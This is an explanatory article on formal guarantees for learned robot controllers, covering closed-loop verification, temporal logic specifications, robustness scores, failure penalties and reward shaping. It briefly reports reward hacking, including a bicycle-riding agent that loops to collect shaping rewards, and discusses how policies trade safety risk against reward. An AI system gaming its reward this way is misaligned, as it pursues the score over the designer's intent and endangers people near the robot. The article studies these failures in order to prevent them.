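# Formal behavioural guarantees for learned robots: what can be certified, and how reward and objective design limits it

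## What a guarantee about a learned robot consists of

A learned robot gets its behaviour from training rather than from written instructions for every situation. Engineers adjust the numbers inside a neural network until the robot performs well, either by copying demonstrations or by trial and error. The trained network then turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. Such networks race drones, steer cars and keep legged robots upright, but even when one has done well in thousands of trials, nobody can say what it will do in the next. A formal behavioural guarantee is a mathematical argument about those untried cases. It shows that, under explicit assumptions, the robot keeps a stated rule, such as never touching a person, or breaks it at no more than a known rate.

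The techniques come from formal methods, the branch of computer science in which people state requirements mathematically and prove that a design meets them. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe such proof as routine in integrated circuit design, and programmers have checked an entire operating-system kernel, seL4, against its specification. Robots are harder to verify because the correctness of ordinary software is relative to a fixed and known machine, as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out, whereas a robot acts in surroundings that its designer only partly knows. For some jobs, such as manipulation with a lot of contact between robot and object, nobody has usable equations (Jansen, Kochenderfer and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Methods Join Forces for Reliable Autonomy*).

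### Policy, plant and closed loop

The policy, or controller, is the rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does. Here it is usually a neural network. The plant is the physical system under control, or the equations that model it. Each command changes the plant's state, which changes what the policy observes and therefore its next command. The policy and plant acting on each other over time make up the closed loop, and almost all questions about a robot's safety are about this loop.

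A small example makes this concrete. A cart rolls in a straight line towards an obstacle. Write d for the distance between them in metres and v for the speed of approach in metres per second. The policy picks an acceleration u, between −2 and 2 m/s², and picks a new one every 0.1 s; in between, the cart holds the last command. The plant is then a pair of equations, in which the prime means "rate of change":

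d′ = −v,  v′ = u,  with −2 ≤ u ≤ 2.

The cart must never touch the obstacle, so d must stay above zero. It must also dock, which means coming to rest no more than 0.5 m from the obstacle. Either requirement is trivial to meet without the other, since the cart could avoid contact by staying parked or come to rest within 0.5 m by crashing into the obstacle.

Suppose the cart approaches at speed v and the policy commands full braking, u = −2. After t seconds the speed is v − 2t, so the cart stops at t = v/2. The speed falls at a constant rate, so its average on the way is also v/2, and the distance covered is the product of the two:

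braking distance = (v/2) × (v/2) = v²/4.

The stopping distance is 0.25 m at 1 m/s, 1 m at 2 m/s and 2.25 m at 3 m/s. No policy, however well trained, can prevent a collision when the cart is 0.9 m from the obstacle and moving towards it at 2 m/s.

The policy has to leave more room to stop because each command lasts 0.1 s. If the cart is 1.3 m away and moving at 2 m/s, braking at once stops it with 30 cm to spare. If the policy instead commands u = 2 for a single period, the cart covers 0.21 m and reaches 2.2 m/s. It then needs 1.21 m to stop but has only 1.09 m, so a collision is certain while the cart is still more than a metre away.

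The braking distance also explains why analysing the network alone, which researchers call open-loop analysis, is not enough. Suppose a tool proves that the network commands full braking whenever d is below 1 m. A cart moving at 1 m/s will then stop in time, but one moving at 3 m/s will not, and only the plant's equations distinguish the two cases. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, states that open-loop tools cannot establish that a control system remains safe over time.

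### What training optimises

Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error kind of training, usually starts from a Markov decision process, or MDP. This is a model made of states, actions and transition probabilities, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. For the cart, the state is the pair (d, v), the action is u, and one step of 0.1 s gives

next d = d − 0.1v − 0.005u,  next v = v + 0.1u.

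Here the next state is certain. On a slippery floor there would be a spread of possible next states, each with its probability.

The designer then adds a reward, a number that the learning algorithm receives at every step, such as 10 for docking and −100 for touching the obstacle. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. With γ = 0.99, a collision 10 s ahead (100 steps for the cart) counts at about 37 per cent of its full penalty.

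An optimal policy is optimal only for its reward and discount factor, and it may still break the rule its designer had in mind. A specification classifies each run as keeping or breaking the rule, whereas a return adds up gains and losses, so a large enough gain can offset the loss from breaking the rule. Seshia and colleagues think the field has to resolve this mismatch between yes-or-no requirements and numerical rewards. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) traces some unsafe robot behaviour to reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score in a way the designer did not intend. Training also only approximates the optimum, so the learned policy would need checking even if the reward were perfect.

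### The four parts

Every guarantee about a learned robot has a specification, a model of the plant and its surroundings, a set of starting states and disturbances, and a strength, whether or not its author lists them. For example, this claim about the cart is precise enough to be true or false: for every starting distance between 3 and 4 m and every starting speed between 0 and 2 m/s, if the cart obeys the equations above, it does not touch the obstacle in the next 10 s. The strength of this claim is that it covers every case, rather than most cases.

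*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly friendly competition among tools that verify systems controlled by neural networks. In one benchmark, which closely resembles the cart example, a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons has to keep its distance when the car in front slows down.

| Part | The cart | The cruise controller |
|---|---|---|
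| Specification | d > 0 for 10 s | For 5 s, a gap of at least 10 m plus 1.4 s times the car's own speed |
| Model | d′ = −v, v′ = u, a new command every 0.1 s | Position, speed and acceleration of both cars, with air drag; a new command every 0.1 s |
| Starting states and disturbances | d from 3 to 4 m, v from 0 to 2 m/s, no disturbance | Own car at 10 to 11 m and 30 to 30.2 m/s; lead car at 90 to 110 m and 32 to 32.2 m/s, then braking |
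| Strength | Every case | Every case |

Other papers divide a guarantee into different parts. Seshia and colleagues list a system, an environment and a property. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, meaning whatever produces the assurance. Both schemes include the starting states in the model, but they should be listed separately because they are easy to overlook. A proof for the cruise controller covers a car whose own starting speed is between 30 and 30.2 m/s, so it does not apply to one that starts at 25 m/s.

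A specification is easiest to write for the robot as a whole. Nobody can write a formula that defines when an image contains a pedestrian, but "keep at least this far from every object" is simple to write down. Seshia and colleagues therefore recommend specifying end-to-end behaviour.

A property proved for a model may not hold for the physical robot if the model is wrong. Suppose the floor is wet and the cart's brakes deliver 1.5 m/s² instead of the 2 m/s² assumed in the proof. The braking distance from 2 m/s is then 1.33 m, and the cart hits the obstacle even though the proof is valid for the model. One remedy is to let the braking strength in the model take any value between 1.5 and 2 m/s² and prove the property for all of them. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) recommends more generally that the claim include the environment, so that its assumptions are explicit. However, each behaviour added to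 the model is another under which the policy must satisfy the property. Seshia and colleagues warn that, for a car in rush-hour traffic, a model broad enough to include everything produces so many spurious failures that verification becomes useless.

Smaller modelling choices matter too. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, convert the competition's benchmarks to discrete time by forward Euler integration, a common method that assumes the plant changes throughout each step at the rate it had at the start. For the cart braking from 2 m/s, this gives a stopping distance of 1.1 m instead of the 1 m given by the original equations, which is an error on the safe side. For a cart accelerating from rest at 2 m/s², it gives a distance of 0.9 m in the first second instead of 1 m, which is a dangerous underestimate. A discrete-time check also covers only the ends of the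 steps, so it can miss a collision between them. For example, a cart that starts a step 1 mm from the obstacle, approaching at 0.1 m/s under full braking, goes 1.5 mm into the obstacle and then reverses, ending the step 1 mm away again.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a rough way to estimate how such errors weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, then a property proved over n steps holds in the real world with a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At the cart's ten steps a second, an ε of one in 100,000 gives a lower bound of 99.4 per cent for a minute of driving and about 70 per cent for an hour. The bound depends on an accurate ε, which has to come from measurement, and such measurements are scarce. Newcomb and Ochoa, in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025 and named limited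 real-world validation as a persistent gap.

Guarantees fall into three kinds by strength of claim. A proof covers every case that the model and the starting set allow. A probabilistic bound allows failures but caps their probability, for instance at one run in a thousand. Enforcement at run time leaves the network unproved and adds a safety filter that checks each proposed command and replaces it if it would lead to a state from which the cart can no longer stop. The guarantee then covers the filter and the plant together, and it depends on a model just as a proof does. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and a sound bound on the probability of failure at level 9. Outright proof is the special case in which that bound is zero.

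### Sound methods and their three verdicts

A verification method is sound if it never reports "verified" when the property is false of the model it was given. Soundness rules out only this kind of mistake, so a tool that always returned "don't know" would be sound.

Real tools do better than that, but they return one of three verdicts: verified, falsified or unknown. The exact set of states that the closed loop can reach is usually too complicated to compute, so most tools compute an over-approximation, a larger and simpler set that certainly contains it. This is why some verdicts are unknown. Suppose that after 3 s the cart's true distance from the obstacle always lies between 0.2 and 0.4 m. If the tool's larger set runs from 0.1 to 0.6 m, the cart is clear of the obstacle at that moment, because the whole set is clear. If the larger set runs from −0.1 to 0.7 m, the verdict is unknown,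 because the overlap with the obstacle may be real or may come only from the over-approximation. An unknown verdict therefore does not imply that the system is unsafe, as Akinwande and colleagues stress.

Their experiments produced all three outcomes. Five tools proved the property for the cruise controller, taking between half a second and 111 seconds, while a sixth either failed or was too imprecise to decide. The car was the same each time, so the "unknown" result was due to the tool. On four of the twelve benchmark problems, sampled runs indicated that the specification does not hold. None of the six tools gave a conclusive result for a quadrotor or a docking spacecraft.

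### Why testing cannot finish the job

"The cart never touches the obstacle" is a claim about every run from every starting state. One collision refutes it, but no number of safe runs can prove it, because the starting states form a continuum and any finite set of trials leaves nearly all of them untested. Suppose the network has a flaw that shows only at starting speeds between 1.413 and 1.414 m/s. A thousand trials, with speeds drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 2 m/s, have a 61 per cent chance of missing that band. Neural networks do have such narrow flaws. Sasaki and colleagues mention the well-known finding that a barely perceptible change to an image can make a trained network misclassify it.

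Falsification, the deliberate search for failures, is much more efficient than random trials and needs fewer assumptions about the robot than proof does. Manganaris and colleagues observe that it differs from verification by a single negation, since falsification looks for a bad run and verification shows that none exists. But a search that finds no failures guarantees nothing. Even a simulated collision may not be real, since rounding errors in the simulator could have produced it. CORA, one of the competition's tools, starts with random simulations and then confirms any violation with a rigorous set-based calculation.

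Trials can support a claim about probability. A million miles without an intervention is decent evidence that a car fails less than about once in a million miles, provided the future resembles the test. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest it might not, because human drivers could grow more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

### The order of the work

A guarantee starts with a specification, which states the requirement in a precise language, usually a temporal logic with operators for "always" and "eventually". The next step is to train a policy to meet the specification. Training matters because no tool can prove that a policy avoids an obstacle if the policy actually hits it. After training, a verifier tries to prove that the policy meets the specification. If the proof fails or takes too long, a filter can enforce the requirement at run time, and tests estimate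 the remaining risk. Finally, somebody has to judge whether the evidence as a whole fits the physical machine. For a commercial product, this can include regulatory certification, which is approval by an authorised body and is separate from mathematical proof.

In practice, a designer who finds a counterexample during the proof goes back to revise the reward, or sometimes the specification. Quick tests also often come early, since it makes sense to spend a minute looking for a crash before spending a week trying to prove that there is none. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on autonomous systems by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers the search for failures before formal methods.

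## Writing the requirement in temporal logic

"The cart must not touch the obstacle, and it must dock" doesn't specify whether the cart has to dock by a deadline or whether it may leave again afterwards. The designer has to settle both points before anyone can prove that the cart meets the requirement. Writing the requirement in temporal logic involves making these choices, because different answers give different formulas.

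### Linear temporal logic

Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977. Its formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about a single state. Two are enough for the cart: *clear*, which is true when d > 0, and *docked*, which is true when d ≤ 0.5 and the speed in either direction is at most 0.01 m/s. A labelling function maps each state to the set of propositions that hold in it. The state d = 2, v = 1 has the label {clear}, and d = 0.4, v = 0 has the label {clear, docked}. A run of the cart produces a sequence of labels, one for each 0.1 s step, and whether the run satisfies a formula depends only on that sequence.

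The tolerance of 0.01 m/s matters because a cart that braked ever more gently would never dock if *docked* required v = 0. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) gives the similar example of the signal e⁻ᵗ, which approaches zero but never reaches it, so "eventually zero" is false.

Formulas combine propositions using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "implies" (⇒) and four temporal operators:

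- ○p, "next": p holds at the next step.
- □p, "always": p holds now and at every later step.
- ◇p, "eventually": p holds now or at some later step.
- p U q, "until": q holds at some point, and p holds at every step before that.

Many papers write X, G and F for the first three. The operators nest, and small changes in the nesting matter a good deal. A cart that stops for an instant at 0.4 m and then backs away satisfies ◇docked. The formula ◇□docked is stricter, since it requires a moment after which the cart stays docked for good, and this is probably what somebody who asks for docking wants. "Clear U docked" looks like a neat way to put both requirements into one formula, but it permits the cart to ram the obstacle once it has docked. The cart's requirement is therefore

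□clear ∧ ◇□docked.

### What a run can refute

Some formulas can fail within seconds, while others can never fail in a finite run. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) sorts formulas into classes along these lines. One class is called "guarantee", which here means only that something happens at least once.

| Class | Example for the cart | Finite run that refutes it | Finite run that confirms it |
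|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-horizon | Clear for the next 100 steps | Contact within 100 steps | 100 steps without contact |
| Safety | □clear | Any run that ends in contact | None |
| Guarantee | ◇docked | None | Any run that ends in docking |
| Recurrence | □◇docked (docks again and again) | None | None |
| Persistence | ◇□docked | None | None |

To confirm a formula here means to show that this one run satisfies it, not that every run of the policy does.

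*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines safety so that a violation happens at an identifiable point and nothing that follows can repair it. A cart that has failed to dock for an hour, however, may still dock in the next minute, so in the worst case one would have to inspect the entire infinite run to show that it never docks. The model can make this unnecessary. Suppose the cart is at rest 2 m from the obstacle and the policy, which depends only on the current state, commands u = 0 there. Every later state is then the same. This loop is a finite description of an infinite run, and it refutes ◇docked.

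For a physical robot, it is usually better to add a deadline. "Docked within 100 steps" is a finite-horizon property, so it can be checked after ten seconds of driving. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a learning algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy after finitely many trials in an unknown environment only if the formula is finite-horizon.

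Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property, which no finite run can violate. The cart's formula already has this form, with ∧ joining the two properties. They need different proofs. To prove □clear, one finds a condition that holds at the start, is preserved by every step and rules out contact. To prove docking, one finds a quantity that measures how far the cart is from its goal and shows that it keeps falling.

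### From formula to automaton

To check a formula mechanically, software usually translates it into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that moves from one to another as it reads the labels of a run. Such an automaton exists for every LTL formula. Manganaris and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a building that has two offices (O₁ and O₂), a conference room (C), a storage room and a break room (B). Its requirement is

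□◇O₁ ∧ □◇O₂ ∧ □(C_busy ⇒ ¬C) ∧ ◇B.

The robot has to keep returning to both offices for ever, stay out of the conference room whenever it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. The brackets in the third part are essential, though the survey's figure omits them. Without them, by the usual convention, □ applies only to C_busy, and the rule becomes "if the conference room is busy for ever, the robot is not in it now".

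An automaton for the patrol, □◇O₁ ∧ □◇O₂, needs only three states. It starts in q₀, which is also its accepting state. One set of rules that works is as follows:

- From q₀, go to q₁ at the next label, whatever it is.
- From q₁, go to q₂ when the label contains O₁; otherwise stay.
- From q₂, go to q₀ when the label contains O₂; otherwise stay.

A run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton enters q₀ infinitely often, which is the Büchi acceptance condition. In the survey's sample run, the robot leaves the storage room, reaches office 1 at step 6 and office 2 at step 16, and then alternates between them every ten steps. The automaton returns to q₀ at step 16 and every 20 steps after that, so it accepts the run. If the robot stayed in office 1 instead, the automaton would remain in q₂ forever and the run would not satisfy the formula.

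The automaton's state also works as a memory. When the robot is in the corridor, the state (q₁ or q₂) records which office it must visit next, which cannot be determined from its position alone. Some training methods use this information.

The automaton for the conference-room rule needs only two states. It enters the second at the first violation and never leaves it. Such a trap is typical of safety properties. In general, the structure of a formula's automaton shows the formula's class, and Spot, a software library for temporal logic, reports the class of any formula a designer enters. The designer can therefore check, before running any trials, whether a trial could refute the requirement.

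### Signal temporal logic and its score

LTL counts steps rather than seconds, and its labels discard magnitudes, so a cart 1 mm from the obstacle gets the same label, *clear*, as one 3 m away. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, addresses both problems. Its propositions compare measured quantities with thresholds, and its operators carry time intervals. For example, □[0,10](d ≥ 0.2) requires the distance d to stay at or above 0.2 m throughout the first ten seconds.

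Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, wrote such rules for a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3. One of them forbids it to linger near obstacles:

□((distance < 0.5 m) ⇒ ◇[0,50](distance ≥ 0.5 m)).

Whenever the robot comes within half a metre of an obstacle, it must move away again within 50 time steps. It met this requirement in 45 per cent of simulated runs, and in 67 per cent after retraining with a changed reward.

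STL gives each run a robustness score as well as a yes or no. The score measures by how much the run satisfies or violates the formula. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) gives the scoring rules, which build on earlier work by Fainekos and Pappas. The inequality d ≥ c scores d − c, and d ≤ c scores c − d. "Not" reverses the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the minimum over its interval, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

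Suppose the cart has to keep a distance of at least 0.2 m for ten seconds and come within 0.5 m at some point in that time:

□[0,10](d ≥ 0.2) ∧ ◇[0,10](d ≤ 0.5).

A sensor reads the distance every two seconds:

| Time (s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d (m) | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| d − 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 − d | −2.5 | −1.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

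The "always" part scores 0.1, the smallest number in its row, and the "eventually" part scores 0.2, the largest in its row. The whole formula scores min(0.1, 0.2) = 0.1. Because the score is positive, the readings satisfy the formula. By Donzé and Maler's theorem, any other run whose distances differ from these by less than 0.1 m at every moment also satisfies it. If the sensor's error is at most 0.05 m, the true distances therefore satisfy the formula too. If the error may be as large as 0.15 m, the cart's true final distance could be 0.15 m, which breaks the rule.

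Like any discrete-time check, the table leaves gaps between readings. Fainekos and Pappas showed that samples are enough if, roughly, the signal cannot move further between two samples than the score allows. If the cart never exceeds 0.8 m/s and the readings come every 0.1 s, the distance changes by at most 0.08 m between readings, so a score of 0.1 on those readings means the requirement also holds between them.

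Donzé and Maler point out that the score can also be as high for a run that barely meets a deadline as for one that meets it with time to spare. If the cart had to be within 0.5 m after 6 s, the run above would score 0.1, but with the same motion delayed by 2 s, the cart would still be at 0.8 m when the deadline came. Donzé and Maler therefore define a separate time robustness, which measures how far events can shift earlier or later before the verdict changes.

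One also cannot compare scores across formulas, since their units may differ, as metres and metres per second do. Sakano and colleagues therefore had to set separate thresholds for severe violations in their two test systems, below −10 for a racing game and below −0.5 for the TurtleBot3. Within a single rule, though, scores can provide information that a pass rate does not. Retraining raised the share of game runs that kept to the track from 8 to 99 per cent, yet the worst score was −19 both before and after.

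### How specifications go wrong

A verifier checks only the formula it is given, and people are bad at noticing when that formula is wrong. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, to judge STL specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. For each specification, participants had to decide whether every plan that met it would win, some plan that met it could lose, or no plan could meet it. They were right 45 per cent of the time on average. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but rewriting the formulas as English text or decision trees made no significant difference. Most worrying for safety, participants tended to approve specifications, so they were mostly right about valid ones and mostly wrong about those that allowed a loss. They were also about as confident when wrong as when right.

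Even people who know the notation write formulas that mean nothing. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked users with a working knowledge of temporal logic to formalise this sentence: at some time in the first 30 seconds, the speed goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. One of them wrote

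◇[0,30]((v > 100) ⇒ □[0,20](v > 100)).

Every possible run satisfies this formula. An implication is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the formula holds if the speed is at or below 100 at any moment in the first 30 seconds. Otherwise, the speed exceeds 100 from the start, and the "then" part holds at time zero. Replacing ⇒ with ∧ fixes the formula. Dokhanchi and colleagues built a tool that finds such cases before any robot exists, by checking whether a formula is always true, never true, or contains a part that doesn't affect whether it is true.

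A robot can satisfy a correct formula without ever meeting the condition that triggers it. A thousand trials in an empty hall would all satisfy the rule "whenever a person comes within 1 m, stop within 2 s", but none would test whether the robot stops. To avoid this, evaluators can check each run for the trigger during the period in which it counts, and discard runs in which it did not occur. In □[0,5](request ⇒ ◇[0,10]answer), only requests in the first 5 seconds count, so a request at second 7 does not affect the verdict. Manganaris and colleagues describe a related case, in which a robot has to keep returning to its charging station and complies by never leaving. They combine the rule with a second objective, such as collecting objects, that gives the robot a reason to leave.

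Checking a formula will not reveal a hazard that nobody put into it. The cart's requirement mentions only what is in front, so a cart that reverses into a person satisfies it. Manna and Pnueli suggest using their classes as a checklist, asking whether a requirement of each kind applies and is already on the list. They call this a partial remedy, and it works better for forgotten kinds of rule than for forgotten dangers. Showing people behaviour instead of formulas might be more productive. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a person only labels example runs and answers questions in ordinary language, and the program infers the formula. Someone who would never have thought of a rule about reversing may well reject a run in which the cart backs into a bystander, if they are shown one.

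Other requirements use terms that no sensor can measure directly, such as "ready" in the rule "do not hand over the object unless the person is ready". Such terms help explain why researchers on human–robot interaction have seldom formalised correct behaviour, as *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) reports. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) replaces readiness with three readings: the person's gaze, the pressure on the object and the position of the hand. A model checker could then prove that the modelled robot never attempts a handover when those readings do not indicate readiness. However, the proof covers only the readings. A person may look at the object, hold it and still not be ready, so the link between the readings and readiness needs separate evidence from trials. Such evidence is also needed when a learned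 classifier determines whether a proposition is true.

Requirements can also conflict. Suppose somebody adds the TurtleBot3's rule against lingering to the cart's specification. The cart must then come to rest at 0.5 m or less, but move away whenever it is closer than 0.5 m. A tool that checks for contradictions would find none, because a cart standing at exactly 0.5 m satisfies both rules. The robustness score reveals the problem because no run can score above zero, so the slightest sensing error can change the verdict. The sensible fix is to exempt the docking target from the lingering rule. Sakano and colleagues instead weight their rules by importance, which helps compare two policies but does not give a prover a consistent formula.

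A requirement can also be free of contradictions but impossible for the plant to meet. For example, no policy can satisfy □clear from states in which the cart is already too close to stop. Dokhanchi and colleagues mention work on robot motion planning that relaxes an unsatisfiable specification until the robot can meet it in its surroundings. For a rule against collisions, it is better to keep the formula unchanged and exclude those starting states from the claim.

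## What rewards, penalties and reward shaping can enforce

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a return and does not take a formal specification as input, so the designer needs a reward whose best policy also satisfies the specification. Designers usually try to achieve this by rewarding progress on the task and subtracting a penalty whenever the robot breaks the rule.

### How large the penalty has to be

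Suppose the cart loses 1 point per second until it docks, and P points if it touches the obstacle. Two policies are available. The fast one docks in 4 s but touches the obstacle in 1 per cent of runs, because the floor is sometimes slippery. The slow one takes 9 s and never touches it. Without discounting, the expected returns are

fast: −4 − 0.01P,  slow: −9.

The slow policy is better only if the penalty P is more than the time saved divided by the probability of contact, which is 500 here. Rarer failures therefore need larger penalties. If better tyres cut the chance of contact to 0.1 per cent, the threshold rises to 5,000. A penalty of 1,000 would rule out the fast policy on the old tyres but allow it on the new ones.

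With a continuous range of policies, there may be no penalty large enough to eliminate the risk of contact. Suppose a cart that accepts a contact probability q can dock in 9 − 50√q seconds, which fits both policies above. For a penalty P, the return is then highest at q = (25/P)². This is 0.25 per cent for a penalty of 500 and 0.0025 per cent for 5,000, but never zero. The formula is invented, but the best policy will still accept some risk whenever the time saved per unit of risk grows without limit as the risk shrinks.

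Discounting weakens the penalty further. With a discount factor of 0.99 per 0.1 s step, a penalty of 500 for a contact 30 s ahead is multiplied by 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so it counts for about 25.

A penalty can also be too small to discourage crashing. If contact ends the run, the cart stops losing a point per second when it crashes. A cart that needs 9 s to dock but could hit the obstacle after 1 s gets a higher return by crashing if the penalty is less than 8 points.

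### When a finite penalty is enough

Under stricter assumptions, a moderate penalty does work. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, start from the safe set, the states from which some allowed control can avoid failure for all later time. They assume that:

- the current state and command determine the next state exactly;
- the reward is bounded, and an optimal policy exists;
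- failure ends the run (if it doesn't, the result still holds with a larger penalty);
- outside the safe set, failure comes within some fixed time, whatever the controller does.

They then prove that there is a finite penalty threshold above which every optimal policy avoids failure from every state in the safe set and has the highest return of any policy that does so. Raising the penalty further does not change which policies are optimal from those states.

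The proof compares staying in the safe set with leaving it. A policy that stays never incurs the penalty, so its return has a lower bound that doesn't depend on P. Leaving guarantees a penalty within the fixed time, so the return from leaving falls without limit as P grows. Once P is large enough, leaving is worse than staying at every state where the robot can do either.

On a dry floor, the cart loses 0.1 points per step, so even a safe policy that never docks has a return of −0.1/(1 − 0.99) = −10. At speeds up to 3 m/s, a cart that can no longer stop hits the obstacle within 1.5 s, or 15 steps. Counting the step that took the cart out of the safe set, discounting leaves the penalty with at least 0.99¹⁶, or 85 per cent, of its weight. Any P above 10/0.85, or about 12, is therefore enough. The slippery floor needed 500 or 5,000 because the same command may or may not lead to contact, which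 violates the first assumption.

The calculation also shows that discounting harms an optimal policy less than the 5 per cent figure suggests. An optimal policy has to be optimal from every state, including the last one from which the cart can still stop, and from that state contact is at most 1.6 s away. The required penalty grows with the delay between the last chance to avoid a failure and the failure itself. A drone that has flown too far to get home on its battery may stay in the air for another 30 s, so it needs a penalty about 20 times as large as if it fell at once.

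Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. It loses a point per second until it reaches the far end, 5 s away, but gains a point per second while it falls. If rewards lose 63 per cent of their weight each second, their formula gives a threshold of 4.4 for a fall that lasts 1 s and 295 for one that lasts 5 s. They conclude that it is better to penalise the earliest state from which failure is certain. For the cart, this means applying the penalty as soon as the braking distance exceeds the gap, rather than on contact.

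The penalty needed to prevent failure also depends on the rest of the reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When they rewarded only arrival at the target orbit, any failure penalty above zero was enough. They then gave 1 point per step for being near the right altitude at any speed. A satellite passing quickly through that band towards a crash also collects those points, and the threshold rose to 111. A different reward, which penalised high speed and thruster use, needed a failure penalty of 136, because it made some safe states score worse than states from which failure was unavoidable.

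In continuous time, the fixed limit on the time to failure is a strong assumption. Massiani and colleagues note that it excludes the usual smooth equations of motion (Lipschitz ones, in which a small change of state changes the motion by a proportionally small amount). For example, if a pendulum is just past the last angle from which its motor could lift it, it falls very slowly at first, and it takes longer to fall the closer it is to that angle. Models with finitely many states always satisfy the assumption.

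Neural networks are a more serious obstacle to using the theorem. The proof requires the values of states inside the safe set to be independent of those outside it, but a network that learns a very negative value for one state also shifts its estimates for neighbouring states. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty suffices for neural network controllers. They also warn that very large penalties can hamper exploration and make the numerical problem badly conditioned. The theorem can therefore help a designer choose a reward, but it doesn't show that a particular trained network is safe.

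### Policies that are random on purpose

Many algorithms used for robots, such as soft actor-critic, add a bonus for randomness to the reward. The bonus is a factor α, called the temperature, times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices over the actions. The optimal policy then picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(q/α), where q is the action's long-run value. This probability is never zero, so no finite penalty can completely rule out unsafe actions.

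In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) proved that, for deterministic models with finitely many states and actions, a large enough finite penalty pushes the probability of every unsafe action below any positive level the designer chooses. The policy that always takes the most likely action is then completely safe.

Raising the temperature α weakens the penalty. Suppose the cart is at the edge of its safe set and has two possible commands, the unsafe one worth 10 points less. The policy picks the unsafe command once in 22,000 times at α = 1 and once in 150 at α = 2. At ten commands a second, the probability of at least one unsafe command during a minute at the edge would be 2.7 per cent in the first case and 98 per cent in the second. A designer who doubles the temperature therefore has to roughly double the penalty too, or have the robot always take its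 most likely action.

Randomness in training can also make a policy more robust. Fewer actions are safe near the edge of the safe set, so the entropy bonus favours states further inside. In one test, Massiani and colleagues rewarded a simulated pendulum for leaning towards 40°, an angle its motor could not hold, and penalised it for passing 90°. Policies trained at higher temperatures stayed closer to upright, and they withstood stronger disturbances when they always took their most likely action. A simulated one-legged hopper also became more robust, but it moved more slowly, and some high-temperature runs produced a policy that stood still. This robustness is an experimental finding that the theorem does not cover.

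### Shaping that leaves the optimum alone

A cart that gets a reward only at the dock may never reach it by trial and error, so designers use reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards to guide it. If these are poorly chosen, the robot can learn to pursue them instead of the task. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, describe an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in a loop instead, collecting the added reward again and again.

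Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of hint in 1999 that rules this out. The designer picks any bounded function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from state s to state s′. Over a whole run, the discounted hints add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. As n grows, γⁿ shrinks to zero and leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state but not on what the robot does. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. If runs end after finitely many steps, γⁿΦ(sₙ) could still differ between policies, so the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of a run.

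With Φ = −d, for example, the cart earns a small shaping reward for each step towards the obstacle and loses most of it when it backs away. From a start at 3 m, the shaping rewards add up to 3 points whether the cart docks permanently, rocks back and forth forever or hits the obstacle.

Because of this invariance, a potential-based hint cannot make an unsafe policy optimal or raise the penalty threshold the way the satellite's altitude reward did. It also cannot repair a bad reward. If the contact penalty is 400, the fast cart is optimal without shaping and remains optimal under any potential the designer chooses.

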